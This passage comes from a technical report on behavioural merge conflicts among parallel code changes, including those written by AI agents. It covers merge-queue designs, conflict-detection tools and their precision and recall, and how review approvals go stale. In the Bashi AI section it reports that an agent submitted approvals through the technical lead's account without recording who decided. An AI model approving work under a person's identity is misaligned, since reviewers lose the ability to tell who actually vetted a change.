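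Nearly all of Plaid's clashes were in Go code. Most showed up as simple compile errors, and few as failed tests. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Java projects. Both results could partly reflect that compilers catch missing names much more easily than tests catch wrong results.

### Early figures on AI-assisted changes

Mergify, another company that sells merge queues, has published recent figures for AI-assisted changes. *State of Merge Queues 2026*, by its chief executive (Danjou, 2026), covers more than 200,000 merges by 477 teams over 90 days. One in 20 merges in private repositories would have broken the main branch, and one in eight in teams of 40 or more developers. Within the same repositories, the rate was 1.9% for AI-assisted pull requests and 4.4% for the rest. Mergify's *Inside the Trenches of CI/CD* reports the same finding from 153,000 merges by 160 teams, so the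 published versions don't all use the same sample.

The lower rate doesn't show that AI-assisted changes clash less, because these rates don't separate clashes from changes that were broken by themselves or hit a flaky test. The AI-assisted changes may also have been smaller, and Mergify advises teams to concentrate their reviews on large changes written by people. The rates are also per pull request, so a team that switched entirely to AI-assisted work and merged 2.3 times as many pull requests would have as many failures as before, even if the rate stayed at 1.9%.

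### Testing one change at a time

A merge queue tests the version that the main branch is about to become, not just the version its author worked on. Rush's *Enabling a merge queue*, part of the documentation for a tool that manages large repositories, explains this with two pull requests. If both have passed review and their own tests, a simple queue works like this:

1. It creates a temporary branch from the latest main branch, adds pull request 1, then builds and tests the result.
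2. If the tests pass, it merges pull request 1.
3. It creates another temporary branch from the updated main branch, adds pull request 2, and tests again.
4. If the tests pass, it merges pull request 2. If they fail, it removes pull request 2 from the queue and leaves the main branch as it was.

If a pull request fails because it clashes with an earlier one in the queue, its author has to make the repair, simply because it came later. Suppose the price cache is first and the bulk update is second. If a test reads a price before and after a bulk update, the queue rejects the bulk update, whose author can now see the cache and add the missing line.

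*Not Rocket Science* (Foster, 2024), a history published by the queue vendor Graphite, traces this design to a program called bors. Its creator, Graydon Hoare, wanted software to "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". GitHub can enforce almost the same rule without a queue by requiring every branch to be up to date before it merges. But developers then have to update and retest their branches by hand whenever somebody else merges first.

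Testing one change at a time is slow. If the build and tests take 30 minutes, the queue can process at most 48 changes a day. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if developers submitted 1,000 changes in a day, the last one would take more than 20 days to merge.

### Testing in batches

A queue can save time by testing several changes together. If the batch passes, the queue merges all the changes after one build. If it fails, the queue uses bisection, which means it splits the batch in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any group that fails until it finds the faulty change.

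If each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, a batch of 8 passes with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. The table also gives the average number of builds, assuming the queue always tests both halves of a failed group.

| Changes in the batch | Chance that the batch passes | Average builds for the batch | Builds per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 66% | 3.2 | 0.40 |
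| 16 | 44% | 6.5 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 19% | 13.6 | 0.43 |

With batches of 8, the 48 builds in a day can process about 120 changes instead of 48. Larger batches don't help at this failure rate, because they fail so often that most of the queue's time goes to bisection.

Bisection can miss a clash if the queue tests both halves against the old main branch. Suppose the price cache is in the first half and the bulk update is in the second. Each half then passes, although the whole batch failed. To find the clash, the queue has to merge the first half and test the second on top of it. It will then report the bulk update as the cause, even though the problem involves both changes.

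A batch can pass even if some versions within it don't work, for example when a later change repairs a fault that an earlier one introduced. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues therefore point out that batching guarantees a working version after each batch, but not after each commit.

Batches are especially slow when people have to find the faulty change. In 2019, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, used a queue that tested a new batch every few hours, and each test run took about four hours. If a batch failed, the queue rejected all of it. Engineers then looked for the faulty change, and the other changes had to wait for another batch.

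### Building before the earlier results are known

A queue can also save time by starting to test a change before the tests on the changes ahead of it have finished. These builds are called speculative because the queue may not use their results.

Suppose that changes A, B, C and D are waiting in that order. A needs one build, on the current main branch. B has two possible builds, one on top of A if A passes and one on the main branch without A if it fails. C has four, because A and B can each pass or fail, and D has eight. Running every possibility takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 builds, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n changes. The queue will use only four of the 15 results, and with ten changes it would use only ten of 1,023.

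An optimistic queue runs far fewer builds by assuming every change will pass. It tests A, A+B, A+B+C and A+B+C+D at the same time. If each build has a 95% chance of passing, there is an 81% chance that all four changes merge after 30 minutes instead of two hours. If B fails, the queue discards the last two builds and starts A+C and A+C+D instead. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that the queues built into GitHub and GitLab work this way.

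Uber's SubmitQueue instead estimates how likely it is to need each build and starts with the likeliest. If each change has a 95% chance of passing and there are no clashes, the estimates for some of the 15 builds are:

| Build | When the queue needs it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | always | 100% |
| A+B | A passes | 95% |
| A+B+C | A and B pass | 90% |
| A+B+C+D | A, B and C pass | 86% |
| B | A fails | 5% |
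| A+C | A passes and B fails | 5% |
| C | A and B fail | 0.25% |

SubmitQueue learns the probabilities from past changes. For each pair, it also estimates the chance that both changes work alone but clash, and subtracts this from the later one's chance of passing. If B has a 95% chance of working alone and a 5% chance of clashing with A, B has a 90% chance of passing on top of A.

SubmitQueue also looks for changes that it can test separately. The build system divides the code into units called targets and records which targets depend on which others. A change affects the targets it edits and everything that depends on them. If two changes have no affected targets in common, the queue tests each without the other and can merge them in parallel.

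The queue also has to account for new dependencies. Suppose one change edits target X while another makes target Z depend on X. The two changes edit different targets, but the merged version of Z will use the new code in X. SubmitQueue catches this by checking the dependencies of both changed versions together.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues compared these designs by replaying changes to Uber's iOS app at 500 an hour, with 500 machines. SubmitQueue's median time to process a change was 1.26 times that of an ideal queue that knows every result in advance. The median was about 9 times the ideal for both an optimistic queue and one that tried every possibility, and 80 times for one that tested overlapping changes one by one.

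Speculation uses a lot of machine time. Juloori and colleagues report that SubmitQueue was stopping 40–65% of its builds before they finished, usually because newer builds looked more useful. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones, even when their own builds had finished. To reduce the stopped builds, Uber set a minimum probability for starting a build. To shorten the wait, it let a small change go first if it passed both with and without the large one ahead of it. The final code is the same in either order, so the queue has already tested the combination.

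After the update, builds per code change fell from 3.4 to 1.9 in Uber's Go code and from 5.4 to 2.0 in its Android code. Before the update, 95% of Go changes waited at most 34 minutes, and afterward they waited at most 19. These figures compare the weeks before and after the update without a control group, so other developments at Uber may have contributed.

### How many changes a queue can handle

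Adding machines helps an optimistic queue only up to a point, because each failure cancels all the builds behind it. If 5% of changes fail, the queue processes 20 on average before it restarts: 19 merge and one fails. With 30-minute builds, it processes 960 changes a day, however many machines there are. With a 1% failure rate, it processes 4,800. In Uber's replay, extra machines did not increase the optimistic queue's throughput. The agents that wrote Lin's web browser made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, a rate of 24,000 a day. A queue could handle that many only if most changes were independent, the tests were much faster, or failures were very rare.

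Flaky tests lower the limit further. If one build in a hundred fails by chance, an optimistic queue of 20 correct changes has an 18% chance of at least one unnecessary restart.

Some people expect agents to overwhelm merge queues. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that queues work for people but not for 100 or 1,000 times as many changes, according to *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. AI Agents Need More* (Danjou, 2026). GitHub (2026) attributes rapid growth in activity since December 2025 to agents and has raised its target for future capacity from 10 times to 30 times its current scale.

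Google reached this limit with human developers. Henderson and colleagues explain that extra machines can run more tests in parallel, but the queue still has to wait for the slowest test. If developers submit changes faster than the queue can test them, the batches keep growing and become more likely to contain a clash. Google therefore accepts that some changes will break its main branch, and runs many of its tests after merging. Foster writes that Google's developers can start work from either the newest version or the latest one that has passed all its tests. The tested version is safer but older, so work based on it may be more likely to clash with recent changes.

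Testing after merging also takes time. Kondareddy and colleagues trained a model to predict which tests were most likely to newly fail, so that Google could run those more often. In an evaluation on three months of data, running a quarter of the tests found 85% of the breaking changes. The median time to detect a failure fell from 107 minutes to 37. At 20,000 changes a day, about 500 more changes would be merged in those 37 minutes, and some might depend on the faulty code.

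Google automatically reverts a change only if it appears to have broken at least ten tests or builds, because the tool that identifies the responsible change is less reliable below that number. Most breaking changes break fewer than ten. A clash such as the stale price might break only one test, in which case it would stay on the main branch until somebody fixed it.

### Clashes that pass through a queue

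Teams can speed up a merge queue by running fewer tests in it, but the queue then misses more clashes. Plaid's full CI run can take 30 minutes, while new commits arrive every few minutes at busy times, and Chepanov and Dashevskii wanted the queue to add less than five minutes. They first left out complex tests and built all the affected code, but this took a median of about six minutes. They then had the queue check only that the code compiles, which cut the median to 1.8 minutes.

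Leaving tests out of the merge queue was a reasonable choice for Plaid, because most of its clashes had been compile errors. But the queue can't detect behavioural conflicts. CI still tests each pull request combined with the latest main branch, though if another change lands after that run starts, the two can conflict without any test failing before the merge.

While trying out the compile check, Chepanov and Dashevskii found that the build tool ignored compile errors in test files. The bug had been there since 2018, and Plaid contributed a fix.

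A queue can also wrongly treat two changes as independent. Uber treats changes as independent if they affect separate sets of packages, but packages can depend on each other in ways that the build system doesn't record. Suppose the price cache belongs to one service and the bulk update to another, and the services share a database but no code. If no package depends on both services, the queue tests the two changes separately and merges both. This would happen even if somebody had written a test that could catch the stale price, unless the build system had a record that the test depended on both services.

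Tests don't cover some rules at all. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours finding the changes responsible, and the launch was considerably delayed.

A performance test in the queue might not have prevented this. If a test rejects only changes that make the app start more than 1% slower than the previous version, a hundred changes that each slow it by 0.5% would all pass, and the app would take 65% longer to start. The test needs a fixed limit on startup time, such as two seconds, to catch slowdowns that build up over many changes.

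Deployment can create combinations that no queue tests. sysdesign-wiki's *Semantic merge conflict* gives the example of code and a database that don't match during a gradual rollout. Suppose a change renames a database column and updates all the code that uses it. The merged version passes its tests, but if the company updates the database first and then its servers one by one, servers still running the old code will look for a column that no longer exists. A safer method is to add the new column, update the code to work with both, and delete the old column only after every server has the new code. Even if these steps are merged in the right order, a merge queue doesn't prevent someone from deploying them in the wrong order.

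### When the queue itself breaks the code

On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue removed code that teams had already merged. It occurred when the queue merged two or more pull requests as a group and squashed each one into a single commit. Some of the resulting commits also undid earlier changes. GitHub counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories.

GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) dates the faulty merges to between 16:05 and 20:43 UTC. GitHub posted its first notice at 19:50, nearly four hours after the problem began. The missing code was still in Git's history, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. The Stack reports that teams had to work out what was missing and restore it themselves.

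GitHub described the incident in a post about the growing load from agents but attributed the fault to a regression in its software, so the incident is not evidence that agents had overloaded the queue.

Tests can easily miss this kind of damage. If a faulty merge undoes an entire earlier pull request, it removes both the feature and its tests, so the remaining tests can all pass. A team could catch the fault by comparing the lines each merge changes with the lines changed in its pull request. For example, if a pull request edits two lines but its merge also deletes 300 lines from other files, the merge is faulty even if every test passes.

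## How well tools find behavioural conflicts in merged code

A project's own tests often miss behavioural conflicts because whoever wrote them usually knew about only one of the two changes. If a merge builds and passes those tests, a tool can still check for conflicts by writing new tests for that merge or by analysing the merged code without running it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on Java projects.

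A tool's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real conflicts that it finds. Both measures are needed because a tool that warns about every merge has perfect recall but low precision.

### Running one test on four versions

A program that generates tests doesn't know what the code is supposed to do. It can only record what one version does and check whether another version does the same. SAM, a tool by Da Silva and colleagues, turns this into a test for conflicts by comparing four versions:

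1. After a clean merge, SAM lists the methods, constructors and fields that both branches changed. If there are none, it stops.
2. It builds the base, the left branch, the right branch and the merge.
3. Test generators write tests that record how the left branch behaves, and others that record how the right branch behaves.
4. SAM runs each test three times on all four versions and discards any test that gives varying results.
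5. It reports a conflict if a test shows one of the patterns below.

| Base | Left | Right | Merge | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | either | fail | The merge lost a behaviour that the left branch introduced |
| fail | either | pass | fail | The merge lost a behaviour that the right branch introduced |
| pass | pass | pass | fail | The merge lost a behaviour that both branches had kept |

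These patterns apply the conditions for semantic conflict freedom to one input at a time.

One of the conflicts SAM found was in HikariCP, a library that manages a pool of database connections. The left branch made a function count a new connection only if a variable called retries was 0. The right branch changed the variable's starting value from 0 to a number from the settings. The merged code no longer counted new connections but still subtracted one after each error. A generated test expected 10 connections. It passed on the right branch but failed on the base, which returned 12, and on the merge, which returned −30.

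Da Silva and colleagues tried SAM on 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges, where both changes in a pair affected the same method, constructor or field. Researchers judged every pair by hand and found interference in 28. SAM detected nine of these (32%) and raised three false alarms, so 75% of its warnings were correct. The nine came from only five merges, which makes the 32% less certain. Two false alarms came from unstable tests that had given the same result three times. The third was real interference, but it was caused by a library upgrade rather than the two edits under study.

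All nine detections fit the patterns in which the merge lost one branch's new behaviour. SAM found nothing with the last pattern, although the jsoup merge that lost both of its redundant calls fits that pattern and inspired the paper's main example. Tests generated for that merge crashed because they used an object they had not set up properly.

Small edits to the generated tests could expose the interference in 13 of the 19 missed cases. Some tests ran the conflicting code but did not check the value that changed. Others passed in an empty value that caused an error too early, or needed a database session that the generator could not create.

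SAM would also miss the stale price from the earlier example. The cache and the bulk update do not change any of the same functions, so SAM would stop at the first step. Even without that restriction, SAM would discard any test that calls the bulk update, because the test would not compile on the base.

Like most studies of these tools, this one counted interference, so some of the 28 cases may be harmless. In one case that SAM missed, from Spring Boot, each branch added a message to the same log, and both developers probably wanted both messages. The 32% therefore doesn't quite measure the share of harmful conflicts that SAM would catch.

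### Tests written by a language model

In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) replaced the test generators with Code Llama 70B, an open language model for code. They used 79 of the 85 pairs and eight configurations, which differed in prompt format and in how random the answers were. The comparison below includes the two most successful conventional generators. EvoSuite searches for inputs that run as much of the code as possible, while Differential EvoSuite searches for inputs on which two versions behave differently.

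| Test generator | Interference found | False alarms | Hours to generate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential EvoSuite | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| EvoSuite | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Code Llama, best single configuration | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Code Llama, all eight configurations | 5 | 0 | 133 |

By Barbosa and colleagues' count, the language model found five conflicts, the same number as EvoSuite, but took about 20 times as long. They nevertheless write that it outperformed EvoSuite.

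It did find one case that the other generators had missed. In the CloudSlang project, each branch had added different items to the same list. The generated test checked that the list had 23 items, as it did on one branch. This is interference by the formal definition, but if the merged list contains all the additions, the result is probably what both developers wanted, as in the earlier example of a person's income.

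The model's main problem was that only 5–12% of its tests compiled. On two simpler programs, the share was three to eight times as high. Each prompt included little more than the method, its class's fields and constructors, and sometimes a summary of the changes. The model generated one response per prompt and could not correct compiler errors. A current coding agent can read the rest of the project, compile its tests and fix them, so these results probably understate what language models can now do. How much better an agent would be at finding the conflicts is unknown.

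### Conflicts in different files and merges of several branches

Parallel agents often edit different functions, a case SAM ignores. TOM, the test generator by Ji and colleagues, follows the dependencies between functions, so it can test an unchanged function that calls two changed ones. TOM looks for two kinds of failure. If a test generated from the merge fails on every branch, the merge has an unexpected behaviour. If a test generated from one branch fails on both the base and the merge, the merge has lost a behaviour. Ji and colleagues prove that these two cases cover every violation of semantic conflict freedom, but a tool still has to find an input that reveals the violation.

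For merges of more than two branches, TOM compares the merge with all of them and tests each branch for lost behaviour in turn.

Ji and colleagues built merges with known conflicts from real bugs in six Java projects. One branch contained the fix for a bug, and the other contained a small artificial edit to code that the fix's test runs. They kept a merge if it was clean but failed the fix's test. For merges of three branches, they added another artificial edit.

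TOM found 45 of the 389 two-branch conflicts (12%) and 87 of the 389 three-branch conflicts (22%), counting a conflict as found if any of several runs detected it. The third branch added another artificial edit, which created more changed behaviour for a test to detect, so the higher figure doesn't mean that conflicts are easier to find in larger merges.

The results for two branches also depend on where the changes were:

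| Location of the two changes | Conflicts | Found by TOM |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Different methods of one class | 79 | 20 (25%) |
| Different classes | 292 | 23 (8%) |

More than half of the conflicts between classes came from one project, Closure, where TOM's tests reached little of the code. In the other projects, TOM found 21 of 124 conflicts (17%).

These merges are a poor model of two correct changes, because the artificial edits are likely to be faults. Every merge in the benchmark also contains a conflict, so the experiment cannot measure TOM's precision or show how many warnings a team should expect on harmless merges.

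### Analysing the merge without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it doesn't have to guess an input that exposes the problem. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* describes a method that labels the lines each branch changed in the merged code and then looks for connections between them. It reports interference in any of these situations:

- A value set by one branch's lines reaches the other's.
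- Values set by both branches reach the same unchanged line.
- One branch's lines overwrite a value that the other's set.
- A condition changed by one branch decides whether the other's lines run.

In the paper's example of the last situation, a function removes vague words from a text. One developer makes it run only if the text contains such words, and another adds a step that removes duplicated words. In the merged code the new step is inside the condition, so duplicated words stay in any text that has no vague ones.

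The researchers tested the method on 99 cases, of which 33 had interference. It gave 46 warnings, of which 20 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 61%. The median case took 18 seconds to analyse, and the slowest took almost 24 minutes.

Of the 26 false alarms, 14 came from refactoring, which changes how code is written but not what it does. Recognising refactorings first could prevent many of these false alarms. Deleted lines are harder to deal with because the method analyses only the merged code, which no longer contains them. It therefore could not detect either change in the jsoup merge.

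On the 75 cases that both methods had tried, static analysis had a precision of 45% and a recall of 60%, while generated tests had a precision of 80% and a recall of 14%. The tests' recall had been 32% on all 85 cases, so leaving out ten more than halved it. These samples are too small to establish the exact rates, but they can show that tests raise fewer false alarms and miss more conflicts than static analysis.

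Making a static analysis more exact can cause it to miss more conflicts. In *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection*, Lira and Santos (2025) ran the same analysis with and without a step that works out which variables can refer to the same object. The extra step greatly reduced false alarms and timeouts, but the analysis missed so many more conflicts that they call the loss of recall prohibitive. They suggest combining the two versions.

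**Information flow.** Barros Filho and Borba (2024), in *Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions*, used JOANA, a tool that security researchers built to find leaks of private data. They treated one developer's lines as the secret and checked whether information could flow from them to the other developer's lines. They found such a flow in about 64% of the merges they evaluated, all of which had a method that both developers had changed. They then examined 35 of these by hand and found interference in 15, a precision of 43%. They did not check merges without a flow, so the recall is unknown. They allowed JOANA up to 24 hours and 120 gigabytes of memory per attempt, and some attempts exceeded those limits.

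**Verification.** SafeMerge, the verifier by Sousa and colleagues, is fast when it works. The 2018 preprint *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* reports a small test of the tool on merges made by the program kdiff3. SafeMerge flagged all seven faulty merges and proved three corrected ones safe, taking less than half a second per merge. It took about 10 seconds on an 800-line program with 32 edits.

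SafeMerge did much worse on TOM's benchmark. It can only handle merges where both branches changed the same method, which left only 18 of the 389. It stopped with an error on 17 of those and had no result for the last one after an hour.

SafeMerge's precision is also disputed. It flagged 13 of the 52 real merges in its original evaluation, and *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* reports its precision there as 85%, or 11 of 13. But on 30 cases that the two studies share, the same paper reports 22%, which is consistent with two correct warnings out of nine. The original evaluation had only two false alarms in total, so the two teams seem to have judged at least five of the same warnings differently. Researchers apparently disagree about what counts as interference, which affects every precision and recall figure here. SafeMerge's recall is unknown because its developers examined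 only the merges it flagged.

**Searching for calls between changes.** The tools above have mostly been tried on single methods. *Detecting Higher-Order Merge Conflicts in Large Software Projects*, by Wuensche, Andrzejak and Schwedes, describes a simpler tool for SAP HANA, a database platform with over 30 million lines of code and about 800 changes a day. Testing a change can take hours, and other changes reach the main branch in the meantime. The tool maps which functions call which, and warns about two changes if they edit the same function, if a function edited in one calls a function edited in the other, or if an unchanged function calls edited functions from both.

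The tool found 21 of 34 build conflicts whose cause was known, a recall of 62%. It found all 11 that came from changed inputs or outputs, but only 8 of the 16 that came from changed or deleted names. A run took 15 to 30 minutes if the tool had already processed the rest of the code.

However, Wuensche and colleagues could not link any of the tool's warnings to a behavioural conflict. They ran it 79 times on a total of 1,489 merges, and it gave warnings in 22 runs (28%). Many of those runs included merges from different days that could not have clashed. Of 22 runs limited to changes that were being tested at the same time, only two (9%) gave a warning.

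Behavioural conflicts may be rare at SAP. However, the researchers checked the warnings against bug reports filed within two weeks of the merge and later resolved, so they would have counted a correct warning about an unreported stale price as a false alarm.

The methods' main results are:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests (SAM) | 75% | 32% | Up to 5 minutes per generator for each build of a branch, plus test runs |
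| Generated tests (TOM) | not measured | 12% on constructed two-branch merges | not reported |
| Static analysis of labelled lines | 43% | 61% | Median 18 seconds |
| Information flow (JOANA) | 43% | not measured | Up to 24 hours |
| Verification (SafeMerge) | 85%, or 22% on shared cases | not measured | Usually under a second |
| Call search (SAP HANA) | No confirmed behavioural conflicts | 62% for build conflicts, unknown for behavioural ones | 15–30 minutes |

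The rows do not rank the methods, because each comes from a different set of merges.

### Language models as reviewers of a merge

Developers could also use a language model to check both changes and the merged code for behavioural conflicts. No 2026 evaluation appears to have measured how many of these conflicts current models find this way or how many false alarms they raise.

The available tests don't measure how well tools find behavioural conflicts. *Merge-Bench* (2026) contains 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 GitHub repositories, but these are textual conflicts that Git had already reported. The benchmark compares a model's resolution with the one the developers wrote, without running any tests. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for the task reproduced the developers' text exactly in 49% of Java conflicts. A good score shows that a model can repair a reported conflict, but not that it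 would detect one that Git doesn't report.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* tested how well a model could predict conflicts, again only textual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the names of the files that two pull requests had edited, but not the code. It recognised 92% of the conflicts between requests that shared a file, but only 2 of the 79 between requests that didn't. The second result reflects the limited input more than the model's ability, since nothing in the file names could reveal those conflicts.

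A model reviewing both the price cache and the bulk update would have the information it needs to find the stale price. Measuring how often it would succeed requires testing it on merges with and without behavioural conflicts, and counting both missed conflicts and false alarms. SAM's 85 pairs could be a starting point, but they come from public projects, so the merges and any later repairs may be in the model's training data. Agents' own unreviewed merges would make a better test, if someone first established which ones were broken.

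### What it means when a tool reports nothing

About a third of the cases in the SAM and static analysis studies had interference. In ordinary work the share is probably much lower, and this makes warnings less reliable. Suppose that a team runs both tools on 1,000 clean merges, that 10 contain a behavioural conflict, and that the tools make errors at the same rates as in their evaluations:

| | Generated tests (SAM) | Static analysis |
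|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found, out of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 52 | 390 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 6% | 1.5% |
| Risk of a conflict if the tool reports nothing | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Each merge has a 1% risk of a behavioural conflict before either tool runs. If the tools give no warning, the risk is still about 0.7%, a reduction of only around a third. The tools' error rates could be better or worse on ordinary merges, but if a tool misses most conflicts, the lack of a warning can't lower the risk much.

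Whether missed conflicts or false alarms matter more depends on the software. For a payment system, it may be worth examining dozens of false alarms to catch one more conflict. In a less critical project, developers would probably start ignoring the warnings. Warnings from generated tests are easier to check because each comes with a test that fails on the merge. Static analysis can point only to lines that might affect each other, and SafeMerge gives no example of an input that triggers the conflict.

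A tool could run the slower tests only on merges that the quick static analysis flags. This would reduce false alarms, since a failing test would have to confirm each warning. The tool would still miss any conflict that the static analysis missed.

A proof from SafeMerge is better evidence than silence, though only within the assumptions described earlier.

SAM and SafeMerge examine only code that both branches changed, and only 7.4% of overlapping pairs of agents' pull requests edited any of the same files. For the other 92.6%, the tools would have nothing to examine, so SafeMerge would not attempt a proof and neither tool would report anything.

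## What a reviewer's approval covers after other changes land

Tools that check merged code miss most behavioural conflicts, so teams also depend on reviewers to notice them. But a reviewer judges a change together with the surrounding code, usually as it was in the version the change was based on. If another change then lands on the main branch, it alters the program around the approved lines without altering the lines themselves.

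### Two approvals and an open page

Suppose every request to a 40-page website goes through central code that sends anyone who isn't logged in to a login form, so the pages contain no login code of their own. Agent A has to let different pages require different kinds of account, so it replaces the central check with a check in each of the 40 pages. Agent B, working from the same base, adds a page that shows customers' invoices. B writes it like the other 40, without login code.

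| Version | The 40 existing pages | The invoice page |
|---|---|---|
| Base | login required | does not exist |
| A alone | login required | does not exist |
| B alone | login required | login required |
| Merged | login required | open to anyone |

A's reviewer confirms that all 40 pages have the new check. B's reviewer confirms that the invoices are correct and knows that the central check protects every page. Both are right about the code they looked at. Git merges the changes cleanly because they edit different files.

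The tests pass too. A's tests request each of the 40 pages without logging in and get the login form every time. B's tests log in and check the invoices. Requesting the invoice page without logging in would expose the fault, but A had no invoice page to test, and B had no reason to retest a central check that already had tests.

Every page in the base already required a login, and both agents kept that rule. Merging their changes is still less safe than merging changes under the earlier rule about employees' last names, because the invoice page depends on a check in another file. The case is closer to one person deleting a department while another adds an employee to it.

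The order of merging makes no difference. If the invoice page lands first, A's list of 40 pages is out of date by the time A's change merges.

### Which approvals the platforms cancel

Code-hosting platforms let a project choose what happens to an approval when things change. Suppose A's change lands first, while B's is approved and waiting:

| Rule | B's approval after A's change lands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
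| Keep every approval | Stays | No extra reviews, but somebody can edit the branch after approval |
| Cancel it when the branch changes | Stays until somebody updates B's branch | Another review after each update |
| Cancel it only when the patch changes | Stays, even after an update | Another review after each real edit |
| Keep it, but rerun the tests | Stays, and the tests pass | Machine time |

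OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains why many projects cancel approvals when the approved branch changes. Otherwise, a developer could get harmless code approved and then push something else, or an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. Cancelling approvals prevents this, but it was not designed for changes in the surrounding program.

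According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the diff (the set of edited lines) when a reviewer approves a change, and can cancel the approval if the diff later changes or the merge base brings in new changes. But when A's change lands on the main branch, B's merge base and diff stay the same. A's change puts B's approval at risk only once someone brings the updated main branch into B's branch. Even then, the reviewer sees the same new page as before, and nothing in the edited lines shows that the check is missing.

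On GitLab, an approval can survive an update that leaves the patch unchanged. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes how it computes an identifier from the patch and compares it with the previous one. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* explains that authors would otherwise have to seek approval again "even when functionally nothing has changed in the proposed code change". The page that B's patch adds used to show strangers a login form and now shows them invoices, but the patch itself hasn't changed, so its approval can survive.

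By default, the code review system Gerrit keeps a reviewer's vote when a developer moves a change onto a newer base, as long as neither the edits nor the lines around them differ. It drops the vote that records a passing build and tests, so the tests have to run again. This takes little effort and catches any clash that a test covers. GitHub's merge queue gives much the same result, because it tests the combined changes without requiring a new review.

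Some settings don't even require tests to be rerun after the target branch changes. GitHub's "loose" option accepts tests that ran on an older version of the base branch, and GitHub warns that they may fail after the merge. In a post about its own platform, Microsoft (2016) described an option that requires only one successful build. If the target branch changes after that build, the platform checks again for textual conflicts but doesn't require a rebuild.

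A project can also name owners for particular files and require their approval. If a security team owned the central login code, it would have to approve A's change but not B's, which touches none of its files.

### What reviewing everything again would cost

Cancelling every waiting approval whenever a change merges is the obvious remedy, but it requires many more reviews. Suppose ten changes start from the same base and each gets one review. After the first merges, the other nine need another review, then the remaining eight, and so on, for a total of 55 reviews instead of 10. Thirty changes would need 465 instead of 30.

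A team can reduce the number of reviews by re-reviewing only the change that is about to merge. Ten changes then need 19 reviews, but nine of those have to happen one after another. At 20 minutes each, those nine take three hours, and for thirty changes the wait is nearly ten hours. The agents may have written all thirty in parallel in less time. This delay is the main argument against full re-review, and it is a strong one when most of the changes are unrelated.

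*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports how often approvals lapsed at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where agents were involved in most pull requests. Over 2.7 weeks, the rule for stale approvals cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 merged pull requests. In 29 cases, the only reason was that somebody had merged the main branch into the pull request's branch. All but one of the 84 requests got a new approval. However, the sample contains only merged requests, and the rule normally blocks a merge without a valid approval, so the high rate of reapproval doesn't show that the second reviews were pointless.

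The records also don't show how carefully anyone looked the second time. For 71 of the 263 merges into the main branch in the last two weeks, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The lead made some of those decisions and the agent made others, but nobody recorded which. Having agents re-review changes takes little of anyone's time, but the new approval may mean only that an agent read the same patch again.

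Manji also checked whether each merge had an approval and a passing test on the last commit of its branch. B's invoice page could pass this check and still be open to anyone, because the last commit on B's branch might not include A's change.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a second review finds a clash with a change that landed after the first. The rate probably depends on whether the reviewer sees only the same diff again or also learns what else has changed.

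### Declaring what a change relies on

An approach that takes less work is to review a change again only if something it depends on has changed. Jones's 1983 paper *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* gives a precise form of this idea for programs that run at the same time and share data. It adds two conditions to each program's specification: a rely-condition, which limits what other programs may do to the shared data while the program runs, and a guarantee-condition, which limits what the program itself may do to that data.

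One of his examples is a search for the first item in a list that passes some test. Several tasks search different parts of the list and share a number that holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the list staying the same and the number never going up, and guarantees that it will change the number only by lowering it to the position of an item that passes. If any task could raise the number, it might erase a result another task had found.

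Two programs A and B can run together if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely-condition:

guar_A(σ, σ′) ⇒ rely_B(σ, σ′) and guar_B(σ, σ′) ⇒ rely_A(σ, σ′),

where σ is the shared data before a step and σ′ is the data after it. Jones requires developers to prove this before they write the programs separately, so that no test at the end can reveal a false assumption.

For code changes, the shared data is the codebase itself, and the two declarations in the login example might be:

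| Change | Relies on | Alters |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the check | The site has only the 40 pages in the base | Removes the central check and adds one to each of those pages |
| B adds the invoice page | Every request goes through the central check | Adds a page |

Each change alters something the other relies on, so whichever lands second should get a new review. The reviewer would know what to look for.

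Fu and colleagues propose something similar for agents, but do not test a solution. For each action, an agent would declare what it read, wrote and assumed, which versions it depended on, which checks must run, and how to handle a conflict. They argue that current systems often synchronise agents' files but not their assumptions.

*Claim Plane* implements part of the idea. Before an agent starts, it declares its base, its planned edits and its dependencies. If another agent changes something the first one relied on, the first agent's work becomes stale, along with any work that depends on it, until the system accepts an updated declaration. In a trial on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, the strictest version passed all six, but only by running the two tasks in every pair one after the other. A version that let half the pairs run in parallel passed three. Running the tasks one after the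 other without declarations passed four, though six pairs are too few to say much about these differences.

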